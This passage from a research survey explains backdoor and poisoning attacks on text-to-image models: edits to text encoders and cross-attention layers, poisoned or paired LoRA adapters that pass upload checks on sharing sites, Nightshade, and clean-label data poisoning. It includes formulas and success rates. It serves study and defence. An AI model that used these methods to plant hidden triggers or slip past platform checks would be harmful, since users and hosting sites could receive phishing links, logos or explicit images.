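Newer models have more and larger text encoders, which might make a backdoor harder to insert. If an attacker alters only one encoder, the others still represent the scene the user asked for. A larger encoder also takes more computation to retrain.

Chen and colleagues tested both points on Stable Diffusion 3, which combines two CLIP encoders with the much larger T5-XXL. They trained backdoors into each encoder separately with the two losses from *Rickrolling the Artist*, then compared combinations of clean and tampered encoders. The table shows the smallest combination that worked about as well as tampering with all three, along with the results of a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

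| Attacker's goal | Encoders altered | Success, full training | Success, added weights | Size of added weights, as a share of all encoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole scene | Both CLIP encoders and T5 | 98% | 99% | 0.20% |
| Replace a dog with another object | Larger CLIP encoder | 100% | 99% | 0.11% |
| Change the style | Both CLIP encoders | 100% | 100% | 0.14% |
| Change an action | Both CLIP encoders | 76% | 77% | 0.14% |

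Replacing the whole scene was the only goal that required all three encoders. With only the two CLIP encoders altered, the attacker's scene still appeared in 70% of cases, even though the generator also received an embedding of the user's scene from the third encoder. The extra encoder therefore gave some protection against this attack, but little against the more limited ones. It gives none to a user who downloads a complete model, with all its encoders, from the attacker.

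Changing an action was the hardest goal. Chen and colleagues tried to turn "pointing" at an animal into holding, touching or kissing it. Altering all three encoders gave no better result than altering two. They suggest that the generator largely determines how figures in a picture relate to one another, so the text embedding has less control over those relationships.

Chen and colleagues call the less demanding method MELT. It uses LoRA adapters, which freeze the encoder's original weights and add the product of two thin matrices to some of them. To change a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, which has a million entries, the attacker can multiply a 1,000-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-1,000 matrix and train only 8,000 numbers. For Stable Diffusion 3, Chen and colleagues trained 6 to 11 million weights, while the three encoders contain almost 5.6 billion, so the size of T5-XXL was not much of an obstacle.

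The test sets were small. Chen and colleagues used 50 captions to test changes of scene and style, and prompts written by ChatGPT to test changes of object and action. They tried five scenes, five objects, four styles and three actions. With 50 pictures, each one changes the result by two percentage points, so the differences between the two training methods are negligible. The gap between 70% and 98% is probably real. The object and action tests used one trigger word each, "dog" and "pointing", in simple scenes, and success might be lower in crowded ones.

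### Editing one layer directly

Li and colleagues dispense with training captions altogether. Their method, TWIST, changes a single weight matrix in one middle layer of the text encoder. If W is the original matrix, the new one is

W′ = W + u · vᵀ

where u and v are lists of numbers. For an input x to this layer, the output becomes

W′x = Wx + (v · x) · u

The factor v · x measures how strongly the input points in the direction v. The attacker chooses v so that this factor is large for the trigger and close to zero for other words. The attacker then chooses u so that adding it moves the trigger's embedding to the target. Suppose the layer receives the trigger "dog" as (1, 0) and the word "boat" as (0, 1), and v is (1, 0). The factor is 1 for "dog" and 0 for "boat", so the edit adds u to the output for "dog" and leaves the output for "boat" unchanged.

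Li and colleagues adjust the edit until the trigger's embedding in several short phrases matches the embedding that a clean encoder gives the target, while penalizing large changes. This took 25 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for the method from *Rickrolling the Artist* on the same computer, and changed about one-fiftieth as many weights.

TWIST had an average success rate of 91.0% on four object swaps, compared with 90.35% for the earlier attack on the text encoder. The 78% improvement claimed in the summary of *TWIST* is over the best attack of 2024, which edits the image generator and succeeded in only 12.75% of these tests. TWIST's main advantage over the earlier text-encoder attack is that it needs no training data and changes fewer weights.

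TWIST also worked on several other models. When Li and colleagues used it to turn dogs into cats, it succeeded in 98% of cases on both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, while the older method succeeded in 0% and 79% respectively. Chen and colleagues got 98% with the older method on SDXL after training both of the model's encoders, so the 79% may come from the set-up rather than from any resistance in SDXL.

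On FLUX.1, which combines CLIP with T5, Li and colleagues edited only T5 and still succeeded in 95% of cases. In Stable Diffusion 3, Chen and colleagues could swap an object through a CLIP encoder alone. The encoder an attacker needs therefore depends on the model and the goal. The edit to FLUX.1 was also less stealthy, raising FID from 29.48 to 32.75, while the same attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised it only from 23.80 to 24.44.

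Users often add their own LoRA adapters to a model, for example to draw in a certain style, and these might disturb a backdoor. Li and colleagues downloaded ten from Civitai and applied them to a model with a backdoor that turned dogs into cats. With the five adapters unrelated to dogs, the backdoor still worked in 88% of cases on average. With the five for drawing dogs, the average was 64%, but results ranged from 97% with one adapter to 0% with another. A user could therefore disable a backdoor by accident, but couldn't rely on adapters to disable one.

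### Ordinary words as triggers

Many of the triggers in *TWIST* are common words. An attacker therefore doesn't need to get a strange character into the prompt, but the backdoor is easier to notice. Although the model behaves normally without the trigger, if every request for a dog produces a cat, users will discover the problem within minutes and few will keep using the model.

A common trigger suits an attacker better when the result still looks like a reasonable answer to the prompt. Li and colleagues made "cola" produce Pepsi, "shoes" produce Nike shoes and "religious symbol" produce a Christian cross. A clean model might draw any of these pictures too, so a user would have to compare many of them to notice that the alternatives never appear. An attacker who wants a more conspicuous result needs a rarer trigger. TWIST worked with an asterisk at the end of the prompt, and the letter ô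 succeeded in 95.4% of cases.

### Damage to prompts without the trigger

The studies of these attacks rely mainly on averages over ordinary captions to show that a backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, instead tested clean prompts close in meaning to the attacker's target. They used the method from *Rickrolling the Artist* to give Stable Diffusion 1.4 a backdoor that made pictures black and white when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" now produced a cat in colour, because the backdoor had damaged the model's ability to produce black-and-white pictures on request.

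To measure the damage, they calculated how far the backdoor had moved the embedding of each prompt x:

drift(x) = 1 − cos(E(x), E′(x))

A drift of 0 means the direction of the embedding has not changed. Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects, such as a woman, a city and a robot, with six ways of asking for a black-and-white picture to make 120 related prompts. Another 120 prompts used the same subjects with neutral words such as "photo" or "image". None of the prompts contained the trigger. They repeated the comparison with two other backdoors, one that made pictures blurry and one that added the concept of a dog.

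| Target of the backdoor | Average drift of related prompts, relative to neutral prompts |
|---|---|
| Black and white | 9.43 times |
| Blurry | 3.17 times |
| Dog | 1.50 times |

Even a drift nine times as large could be too small to spoil a picture, so Chen and Zhu also generated pictures with the clean and the tampered encoder from the same random noise. They used a clean CLIP model to compare how well the pictures matched the prompt. For the black-and-white backdoor, the match became significantly worse for related prompts than for neutral ones (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). In the worst cases the CLIP score fell by 0.10, or about a third.

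The difference was not significant for the dog backdoor (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu still see hidden damage in the most affected prompts, but their evidence is thin. Among the worst 5% of prompts, the CLIP score fell by at least 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for neutral ones. Among the worst 1%, the neutral prompts did slightly worse. The dog backdoor therefore came close to meeting the condition of normal behaviour, while the black-and-white backdoor clearly did not.

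Averages hid the problem because few captions in a general test set ask for a black-and-white picture. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 captions do, and that their CLIP score falls from 0.30 to 0.25. If the other captions are unaffected, the average falls from 0.3000 to 0.2995, which is too small a change to notice. FID would also barely change, since 100 pictures in colour instead of black and white have little effect on the statistics of 10,000. The utility loss probably has the same weakness, because it protects clean captions on average, so training does little to preserve a style that those captions rarely mention.

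Chen and Zhu explain the damage with the geometry of the embeddings. They write d(x) for the difference between the tampered and the clean embedding of x. For a prompt that differs from the target x₀ by a small step δ,

d(x₀ + δ) ≈ d(x₀) + J · δ

where the matrix J describes how quickly the difference changes as the meaning moves away from the target. The utility loss keeps the target itself roughly in place, so d(x₀) stays small. But the backdoor loss pulls many unrelated captions towards the target, and this distorts the region around it. A large J means that prompts close to the target can move a lot even though the target hardly moves.

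They tested this by comparing each prompt with close neighbours, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo" of the same subject. For each pair, they divided the difference between the amounts the backdoor moved the two prompts by the distance between the prompts in the clean encoder. A difference of 0.05 between prompts 0.10 apart would give a ratio of 0.5. These ratios were higher for black-and-white prompts than for neutral ones. The backdoor also moved groups of prompts together, along a few shared directions. Chen and Zhu suggest that styles are more fragile than objects because the same style direction applies to many subjects, while the prompts about dogs occupy a more compact region. This fits their measurements, but three targets are too few to show that it holds for styles and objects in general.

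The damage also depends on how the attacker inserts the backdoor. Chen and Zhu tried a different method, training only the embedding of one new placeholder word and freezing the rest of the encoder. With the same black-and-white target, related and neutral prompts produced almost equally good matches, apart from a few outliers.

Neither of the newer attacks on the encoder has passed a comparable test. Chen and colleagues checked how well pictures matched clean prompts on just 50 general captions, and Li and colleagues used 10,000 from the same collection. The formula for TWIST gives some reason to expect side effects. In the example with "dog" at (1, 0), a related word such as "puppy" might reach the layer as (0.6, 0.8). The factor v · x would then be 0.6, so the edit would also push "puppy" more than halfway towards the attacker's target. Backdoors that developers use to remove unwanted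 words might have similar side effects. An encoder that ignores words for nudity might also handle prompts about swimwear or classical sculpture badly, and an average over general captions would not show it.

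## Backdoors in the image generator and in shared add-ons

Replacing a suspect text encoder with the official copy doesn't remove a backdoor in the image generator, which can receive a correct embedding and still produce the wrong image. An attacker can alter the generator directly or publish a LoRA adapter, a file that changes the generator when a user loads it.

### Editing the layers where text meets image

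In each cross-attention layer of the generator, one matrix turns the prompt's embedding into keys, which determine where each token acts, and another turns it into values, which determine what each token adds. If the trigger produces the same keys and values as another word, the generator draws what that word describes.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, calculated this change directly instead of training the model. If W is one of these matrices, c the embedding of the trigger and t the embedding of the target, they look for a new matrix W′ that minimises

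‖W′c − Wt‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term is small when the new matrix treats the trigger as the old one treated the target. The second limits how far the matrix changes, with λ setting the balance. The problem has an exact solution. For a trigger with a single embedding vector, it is

W′ = W + W(t − c)cᵀ / (|c|² + λ)

Like the TWIST edit to the text encoder, this edit does not affect words whose embeddings are at right angles to the trigger's. If c is (3, 0), t is (0, 3) and λ is 1, then |c|² is 9 and the edit moves the trigger's output nine-tenths of the way to the target's.

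The edit needs no pictures or captions because the model can already generate the target. The attacker needs only the weights and the embeddings of two phrases. Wang and colleagues made the edit in one second, changing 2.2% of the generator's weights.

The backdoor can also affect words that resemble the trigger. With "beautiful cat" as the trigger, "beautiful" or "cat" alone could set it off, so Wang and colleagues added terms that preserve the outputs for each word on its own. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat" then produced a zebra in all 1,000 test pictures. Sample pictures show the backdoor working in longer prompts too. Five backdoors at once still succeeded in 99.5% of cases, but each additional one changed ordinary pictures more.

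Nobody reading a prompt about a beautiful cat would suspect that it contained a trigger. In another example, "stop sign" produces pictures of speed limit signs. If someone trained a traffic-sign recogniser on these pictures without checking them, the error could end up in a vehicle.

An attacker needs training images when the target is something the model can't already draw, such as one particular object. *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes AttnBackdoor, which trains the key and value matrices on three to six pictures of the target. In one example, adding a special marker to a prompt for an apple makes the model draw a pistol. The training also includes ordinary pictures of apples, so that the model links the pistol to the marker and not to the fruit. Including such pictures reduced the rate at which the backdoor activated by mistake from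 85.3% to 11.2%, which is still high enough for users to notice.

The same paper compares this attack with an edit to the text encoder. Further training on pictures of Pokémon weakened both backdoors, but the one in the generator lasted longer. An attacker therefore has a reason to choose the generator if users are likely to adapt the model.

### Personalisation

Personalisation teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures. A user might supply five photographs of a dog and a made-up name for it, then ask for that dog on a beach. An attacker can use the same process to link a phrase to pictures of something it doesn't describe.

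Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, distinguish attacks that add a new token to the model's vocabulary from attacks that give existing tokens a new meaning. They found that new tokens worked much better and did less damage to the model. But a made-up word is easier to spot in a prompt than a familiar one.

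Other researchers' tests of the attack gave different results. Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 69.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 using six pictures, and the FID rose from 16.16 to 21.06. In a later test on the same model, the success rate was 74.5% and the FID hardly changed.

### Changing one small part of the generator

An attacker can plant a backdoor by training only part of the generator. The generator in Stable Diffusion shrinks the latent and then enlarges it through a series of blocks. In *BadBlocks*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained only parts of the enlarging stage and found its final block especially important. They changed 18 million of the model's 1,066 million weights, compared with 859 million in an attack that trains the whole generator. This reduced the memory required from 18.5 to 5.6 gigabytes, which an ordinary gaming graphics card can provide.

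The attack succeeded more than 99.8% of the time on each of three models. The FID rose slightly on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell on the other two. Training more blocks did not reliably strengthen the backdoor and sometimes weakened it. *STEDiff* similarly describes much of the usual backdoor training as redundant. Unlike the one-second edit, BadBlocks needs a set of training pictures, and the quality of the target was poor when fewer than 10% of them carried the backdoor.

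BadBlocks works with many kinds of trigger. Wu and colleagues used a Greek letter, a phrase and an invisible character. A program that lists the character codes in a prompt would find the invisible character.

### Triggers made of meaning

The attacks so far rely on a fixed string, which a defender could find by trying many words and characters. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed that weakness by using a whole scene as the trigger. Their main example is a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. The backdoor also activates when the prompt says "kitty" instead of "cat" or "pursuing" instead of "chasing".

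Their method, SemBD, also changes the key and value matrices, but it trains them to minimise

Σ‖W′cᵢ − Wt‖² + λ Σ‖W′pⱼ − Wpⱼ‖²

Here the cᵢ are the embeddings of 11 paraphrases of the scene, t is the embedding of the target, and the pⱼ are the embeddings of fragments that lack part of the scene. The first sum maps every paraphrase to the target. The second sum keeps the model's response to the fragments unchanged. The attack generalises to new wordings because the text encoder already gives paraphrases similar embeddings.

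In Stable Diffusion 1.5, SemBD succeeded on all 100 paraphrases that were not used in training. Without the second sum, fragments of the scene also set off the backdoor in 77.8% of cases. With it, the rate was 3.0%, and 5.7% in SDXL. In a harder test with complete sentences, the backdoor in SDXL went off in 37.8% of prompts that left out the cat and 30.0% of those that left out the garden. The highest rate in Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 17.8%. The trigger is therefore rather imprecise, and users who describe similar scenes might discover the backdoor by accident.

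Searching prompts for strange words or characters will not detect such a trigger, because every word is ordinary and no single word is essential. But the attacker has less control over when the trigger appears. Few people ask for a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, so the attacker must choose a more popular scene or persuade someone to use a prepared prompt.

### Backdoors that need two tampered parts

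People who build their own image systems often take the text encoder from one source and the generator from another. In *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) split a backdoor between the two. When the prompt contains the trigger, the tampered encoder puts a fixed pattern into the embedding. The tampered generator draws the attacker's picture only when it receives that pattern.

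With the tampered encoder and generator both in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack changed the style in about 94% of cases. When the target was a preset picture, the output was almost identical to it, with a structural similarity of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match). The similarity was only 0.11 when the generator was tampered with but the encoder was clean. For a tampered encoder with a clean generator, Jiang and colleagues show sample pictures but give no figure. The trigger, such as a Cyrillic letter or the word "McDonald", is still in the prompt, but a tester who tries it on either part separately won't see the attacker's picture.

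*LoRango* (2026) describes a backdoor with no trigger in the prompt. It consists of two LoRA adapters, each of which does something useful, such as adding a style. The backdoor activates when a user loads both. The first adapter adds a faint signal to the generator's internal activations. The second contains two branches that normally cancel each other out. Its effect is roughly

R = u · [φ(b + δ) − φ(b)]

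where u is the change the attacker wants, b is the normal input to both branches, φ is a curved function already present in the generator, and δ is the shift caused by the first adapter's signal. Without the first adapter, δ is 0 and the two terms cancel. If b is 0 and the partner adapter raises δ to 1, the bracket becomes about 0.84 and most of u reaches the picture.

Together, the two adapters produced the attacker's result in 98.7% of pictures in SDXL and 97.9% in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Either adapter alone did so in 2.8% to 4.6%. In a test with four such pairs, mismatched adapters activated a backdoor in only 0.5% of cases. The attack also worked in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, but those tests used only 20 samples per condition.

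Neither reading the prompt nor testing the adapters one at a time can reveal this backdoor. A site would have to test combinations, and 1,000 adapters form 499,500 pairs. But the attack works only if the victim happens to choose both files from a very large selection.

### How adapters spread

LoRA adapters are usually 2 to 200 megabytes, small enough to download and share easily. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this sharing on Civitai and Liblib, two sites that also let people generate pictures online. It cites a case study by the computing company Runpod, which counted 868,069 adapters trained through Civitai in a month. Users choose adapters by their preview pictures, ratings and download counts. They then combine several, sometimes merge them into one file, and upload the result for others.

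Merging helps a backdoor to spread because it adds the adapters' changes together. If A₁ and A₂ are the changes two adapters make to a weight matrix W, the combined model uses

W + α₁A₁ + α₂A₂

where the user chooses the strengths α₁ and α₂. The backdoor in A₁ remains in the sum unless A₂ happens to counteract it or the user makes α₁ too small. The person who uploads the merged file may not know that it contains a backdoor.

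A single poisoned adapter is enough for a backdoor attack. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) presents an attack disguised as a harmless adapter, which succeeded in 90.3% of cases on SDXL in the tests reported in *LoRango*. Chen, Li and colleagues designed PoisonLoRA to make a backdoor survive what users do to adapters. During training, the method repeatedly estimates which small change to the adapter's weights would most harm the attack or the adapter's normal function, then trains the adapter to work despite that change.

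Two kinds of attack were tried. In the first, an ordinary word such as "sportswear" adds a Nike logo to the picture, or another common word adds a link to a phishing site. The user is the victim and has no reason to find the word suspicious. In the second, a secret password makes a harmless-looking adapter produce sexual or bloody pictures. The person typing the password is working with the attacker, and the victim is the site that hosts the adapter.

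On DreamShaper, a community version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the four kinds of content appeared in 84.8% to 100% of pictures across five adapters each, with an average of about 93%. Older attacks succeeded in at most 7.4% of cases with the same small training set, although most were designed for much more data.

### Whether the backdoor survives merging

Chen, Li and colleagues merged a poisoned adapter for an oil-painting style with a clean one. The table shows how often the attacker's content appeared when the prompt contained the trigger, with and without the words that activate the two adapters' normal styles.

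| Content | Strength of clean adapter, relative to poisoned one | Trigger only | Trigger and both style words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing link | 0.66 | 82.8% | 98.6% |
| Phishing link | 1.00 | 76.0% | 97.0% |
| Phishing link | 1.50 | 29.4% | 72.8% |
| Sexual content | 0.66 | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Sexual content | 1.00 | 80.4% | 83.0% |
| Sexual content | 1.50 | 46.4% | 50.2% |

The backdoor still worked when its adapter was merged with a clean one at equal strength, but it weakened considerably when the clean adapter was stronger. The phishing attack worked best when the prompt included the style words, as prompts for these adapters normally do.

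Chen, Li and colleagues also tested repeated merging on Civitai, combining a poisoned adapter with one clean adapter after another. After five rounds, the logo and the phishing link still appeared in all 100 test pictures. Every merge used equal strengths, so the test does not show what would happen if users repeatedly lowered the poisoned adapter's strength. The attacks also worked in 94% to 100% of pictures when the researchers switched to three other base models on the site.

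The logo attack was less stealthy than the phishing attack. The Nike logo appeared in 8% to 24% of Civitai pictures whose prompts did not contain the trigger, depending on the sampling method. Some users would probably notice, though they might blame the model's training data.

### What the sharing sites check

According to Chen, Li and colleagues, the sites use automated scanners and human reviewers to check an adapter's preview pictures. The sites also compare file hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, to catch people who repost someone else's work. The researchers found no check for hidden functions in the weights.

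All of their poisoned adapters passed the upload checks and worked in the sites' own image generators. The researchers tried only the logo and phishing attacks there, because sexual or bloody pictures would have broken the sites' rules. They kept the adapters private and deleted them afterwards, so the test doesn't show whether later scans or user reports would have caught them. Both sites acknowledged the findings but did not describe any plans to fix the problem.

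The attacker also has to attract downloads. In a pilot, look-alike versions of popular adapters gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. The copies were presumably clean, since the researchers state that no poisoned adapter was public. The pilot suggests that an unknown uploader can find initial users quickly, but it does not show that a poisoned adapter would spread widely.

### How the attacks compare

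The table gives the main result for each attack. The last column shows the effect on pictures made without the trigger. Where it lists two values, the first is the clean model's.

| Attack | Model | Targets tested | Success rate | Effect on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1, then 5 at once | 100%, then 99.5% | FID 16.16 → 16.29 (one target) |
| AttnBackdoor | Mainly Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1 in the main test | 97.2% | FID 38.48, compared with 28.64 for an encoder edit |
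| Personalisation, tested by Wang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1 | 69.8% | FID 16.16 → 21.06 |
| BadBlocks | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Preset picture, with 3 kinds of trigger | 99.95% | FID 17.98 → 18.78 |
| SemBD | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 99.7% to 100% | FID 24.49 → 23.83 |
| Split between encoder and generator | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2 | About 94% for style; similarity of 0.95 for a preset picture | FID 17.12 → 17.69 to 18.24 |
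| LoRango | SDXL | 4 | 98.7% | CLIP score 34.26 → 34.12 |
| PoisonLoRA | DreamShaper | 4 | 84.8% to 100% | FID of 90 to 214 between clean and poisoned adapters, compared with 186 for a new random seed |

The FID values can be compared only within a row. Three studies measured a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 and got 16.16, 17.98 and 24.49, so the differences between studies are larger than the effect of most of the attacks. The values for PoisonLoRA are high because that study compared small sets of generated pictures with each other instead of with real photographs.

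Success rates also depend on the test. EvilEdit reached 100% in two studies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 73.2% in the SDXL test reported in *LoRango*. One encoder backdoor worsened results for prompts related to its target, but the averages didn't show this, so a nearly unchanged FID doesn't rule out similar damage here.

### No documented cases in circulation

In all of these studies, researchers attacked models or adapters they controlled. The PoisonLoRA tests came closest to real conditions because they used live sites, but no member of the public received a poisoned file. None of the studies reports finding a backdoored image generator or adapter in circulation.

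This is only weak evidence that no such files exist. If the sites don't inspect weights, a backdoor with a rare trigger could go unnoticed for a long time, and an occasional logo looks like an ordinary quirk of the model. But the successful uploads show only that an attack is feasible, not how often anyone has tried one.

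## Poisoned training data

An attacker who tampers with a model's weights or publishes an adapter has to get people to download the file. Someone who poisons training data can instead post pictures on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. If the attack works, the flaw ends up in the official model, so checking that their copy is genuine does not protect users from it.

### Poisoning and backdoors

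Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data, whatever the effect. It is one of several ways to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour tied to a trigger. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) makes a similar distinction for image recognition, where targeted poisoning changes the model's answer for one particular picture, while a backdoor responds to a small patch that the attacker adds to pictures.

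Nightshade, a tool that artists use against unwanted scraping, poisons a model without adding a backdoor. A model trained on enough of its altered dog pictures draws something else for anyone who asks for a dog. The attack in *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) uses poisoned data to add a backdoor. It mixes 100 poisoned picture-caption pairs into 9,900 clean ones, and a model trained on the mixture misbehaves when the prompt contains the trigger. The models in that study are autoregressive, meaning they produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. EvilEdit adds a backdoor by rewriting the generator's weights directly, so it needs no poisoned data.

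Attacks on ordinary words can be hard to classify. Both Nightshade and TWIST, the backdoor that edits one layer of the text encoder, can make "dog" produce a cat. They differ mainly in their aim. Someone who plants a backdoor tries to confine the damage to the trigger, whereas Nightshade is more effective if the damage spreads.

### Why a few hundred pictures can matter

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier poisoning attacks typically needed nearly 20% of the training set to be poisoned. For a model trained on billions of pictures, that would mean hundreds of millions of poisoned ones. But a model learns what a dragon looks like mostly from pictures with captions about dragons, and the paper puts the usual number of examples for a single concept only in the thousands.

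Suppose a training set has 1 billion pairs, of which 2,000 show fountain pens. An attacker who adds 500 poisoned pen pictures controls only 0.00005% of the whole set but 20% of the pen examples. If the same set had 10 million pictures of women, 500 poisoned ones would make up only 0.005% of the examples for "woman", so common concepts are much harder to poison.

Updating a finished model is easier to poison than its original training. If the developer later trains the model on 100,000 new image-caption pairs, of which only 20 show pens, adding 80 poisoned pen examples would make 80% of the new pen examples poisoned.

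### How Nightshade works

The obvious way to make "dog" produce cats is to caption cat photographs as dogs, but a person or a program that compares pictures with captions would notice. Nightshade starts with a real picture of a dog and an accurate caption. It then looks for a small change δ to the picture x that minimises

distance(F(x + δ), F(a))

where a is a picture of a cat and F is the part of the image model that turns a picture into features. A limit on δ keeps the change hard to see. A person still sees a dog, but the model receives something close to a cat's features alongside the word "dog".

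Shan and colleagues also made each poisoned picture as effective as possible. They used generated pictures of the cat as targets because these are more uniform than photographs, so the poisoned examples all change the model in the same way. Fewer than 100 poisoned examples were enough to control what SDXL generated for a chosen prompt. In that test, they further trained an already trained model, so the number applies more directly to an update than to training from scratch on billions of pairs.

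The damage spreads to related concepts because the text encoder gives related words similar embeddings. Poisoning "fantasy art", for example, also spoiled pictures of dragons. After attacks on about 250 separate concepts, SDXL could no longer produce meaningful pictures even for untargeted prompts.

In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues used poisoning to make a model produce unsafe pictures for harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat". If the effect spreads to similar prompts, users are more likely to notice it, so this spread is less useful to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

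### The dispute over protecting artists

Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a defence for artists against scrapers that ignore opt-out notices. A single artist probably can't spoil a large model, but many artists might make scraped pictures risky enough that developers pay for licensed ones. The same team's earlier tool, Glaze, makes it harder for a model to copy an artist's style. People have downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

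Critics mainly doubt that the protection lasts. An artist has to choose it before publishing a picture, while a developer can try any removal method afterwards, including ones invented years later. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) cites studies in which added noise, upscaling or JPEG compression weakened such protections.

The Glaze team has contested some of this work. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested one removal method with its developers' code and found that it had little effect for artists who were not famous historical figures and also harmed the results for unprotected pictures. *GLEAN* (2024) reports that after others removed Glaze's changes by adding noise and then upscaling, the team released version 2.1, which it said was more resistant.

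Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) presented a stronger challenge in *LightShed*. Because anyone can download the protection tools, the researchers could produce as many protected pictures as they needed and train a network on them to estimate the change that a tool made to a picture. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed then subtracts this estimate to recover a clean picture. LightShed recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms. In TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), the team writes that the tools offer only "a false sense of protection".

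That judgement is fair for an artist who relies on the tools to keep a style out of a model. It is less clear that LightShed defeats Nightshade's broader purpose. A developer who detects a Nightshade picture and discards it has done what the artist wanted. The artist loses only if the developer cleans the picture and trains on it anyway. Cleaning takes computing time and makes it harder for the developer to claim that the scraping was innocent. LightShed's code is available only on request and for research, though a large company could presumably build something similar.

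Newer protections may be harder to remove. *BlurGuard* (2025) relies little on the fine detail that many removal methods suppress, and it withstood all seven methods in its tests, while the older protections failed. However, it is designed to stop people from editing a picture with AI, which is a different problem from spoiling a model's training.

### BadT2I: backdoors from pictures and captions

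In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) used altered image-text pairs to plant three kinds of backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They call the method BadT2I. The trigger was usually an invisible character at the start of the prompt.

The pixel backdoor puts a small preset image in the top left corner of every picture. To plant it, Zhai and colleagues pasted the image into training pictures and added the trigger to their captions. The object backdoor replaces one thing with another, such as a dog with a cat. For this they took 250 pictures of cats, changed "cat" to "dog" in the captions and added the trigger. They then trained the model to minimise

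‖ε(z, t, "dog" with trigger) − ε₀(z, t, "cat")‖²

Here z is the noisy latent of a cat picture at step t, ε is the noise the model predicts, and ε₀ is the prediction of a frozen copy of the original model. The altered model learns to respond to the triggered dog caption as the original model responds to the cat caption. A second term, with equal weight, uses 250 ordinary dog pictures to keep the model's response to normal captions unchanged. The style backdoor works the same way, except that the frozen copy receives the caption with a phrase such as "black and white photo" added.

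| Backdoor | Targets tested | Success rate | FID (clean model: 12.97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 3 | 88.5% to 98.8% | 13.00 to 13.44 |
| Object | 2 | 65.8% and 73.0% | 12.75 and 12.95 |
| Style | 3 | 60.1% to 75.7% | 13.16 to 13.25 |

The model learned the pasted image fastest, in 2,000 training steps, and needed 8,000 for an object or a style. The object backdoor extended to related words. With the trigger, "puppy" produced a kitten, although no training caption had mentioned puppies. The pixel backdoor persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on ordinary data.

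BadT2I assumes that the attacker has much more than access to data, despite the paper's title. The attacker chooses the loss function and runs the training, for example as a contractor or as the publisher of a supposedly clean model. Someone who could only insert image-text pairs into another developer's training set could not add the loss term that protects normal behaviour. When Zhai and colleagues trained without that term, image quality was worse and the backdoor was weaker.

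Later attacks needed fewer poisoned examples. In *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report success rates above 90% with 10 carefully made samples, compared with 85% for an earlier attack that had to poison 5% of the data.

### Clean-label backdoors

Researchers call a poisoned pair "dirty-label" if the caption does not match the picture and "clean-label" if it does. Dirty-label pairs are fairly easy to filter, because a developer can calculate the CLIP similarity between each picture and its caption and discard pairs below a threshold, often 0.2. A violent picture with a caption about a dog would probably fall below it.

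*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2026, describes the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models. Like Nightshade, the attack shifts a picture's features towards something else without changing its visible content. The trigger combines a particular synonym with a particular sentence structure, so the caption still describes the picture accurately in ordinary English. Filters that look for mismatched pairs, forbidden pictures or strange characters are therefore unlikely to detect the attack.

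PaperNotes, a site that summarises research papers, gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. With 50 poisoned pairs, the attacker's content appeared in an average of 97.2% of triggered pictures, as judged by people. Content filters flagged none of the poisoned training pictures but all of those from two dirty-label attacks. Three people checked the 50 poisoned pairs mixed with 150 clean ones and accepted every poisoned pair as consistent.

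The attack also needs harmless "cover" pairs that contain only the synonym or only the sentence structure. Without them, the synonym alone set off the backdoor in 80.1% of cases and the structure alone in 86.6%. With them, these rates fell to 1.9% and 4.7%. But the cover pairs add to the data the attacker has to plant. The main test used 300 of them, so the attacker supplied 350 of the 3,650 training pairs, almost 10%. Planting that share is plausible when a hobbyist trains on a small downloaded collection, but much less so when a company trains on millions of pictures.

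The attacker's exact wording must also remain in the captions until training. Many developers now replace web captions with machine-written ones, which would probably remove the trigger.

### Misleading the models that write captions

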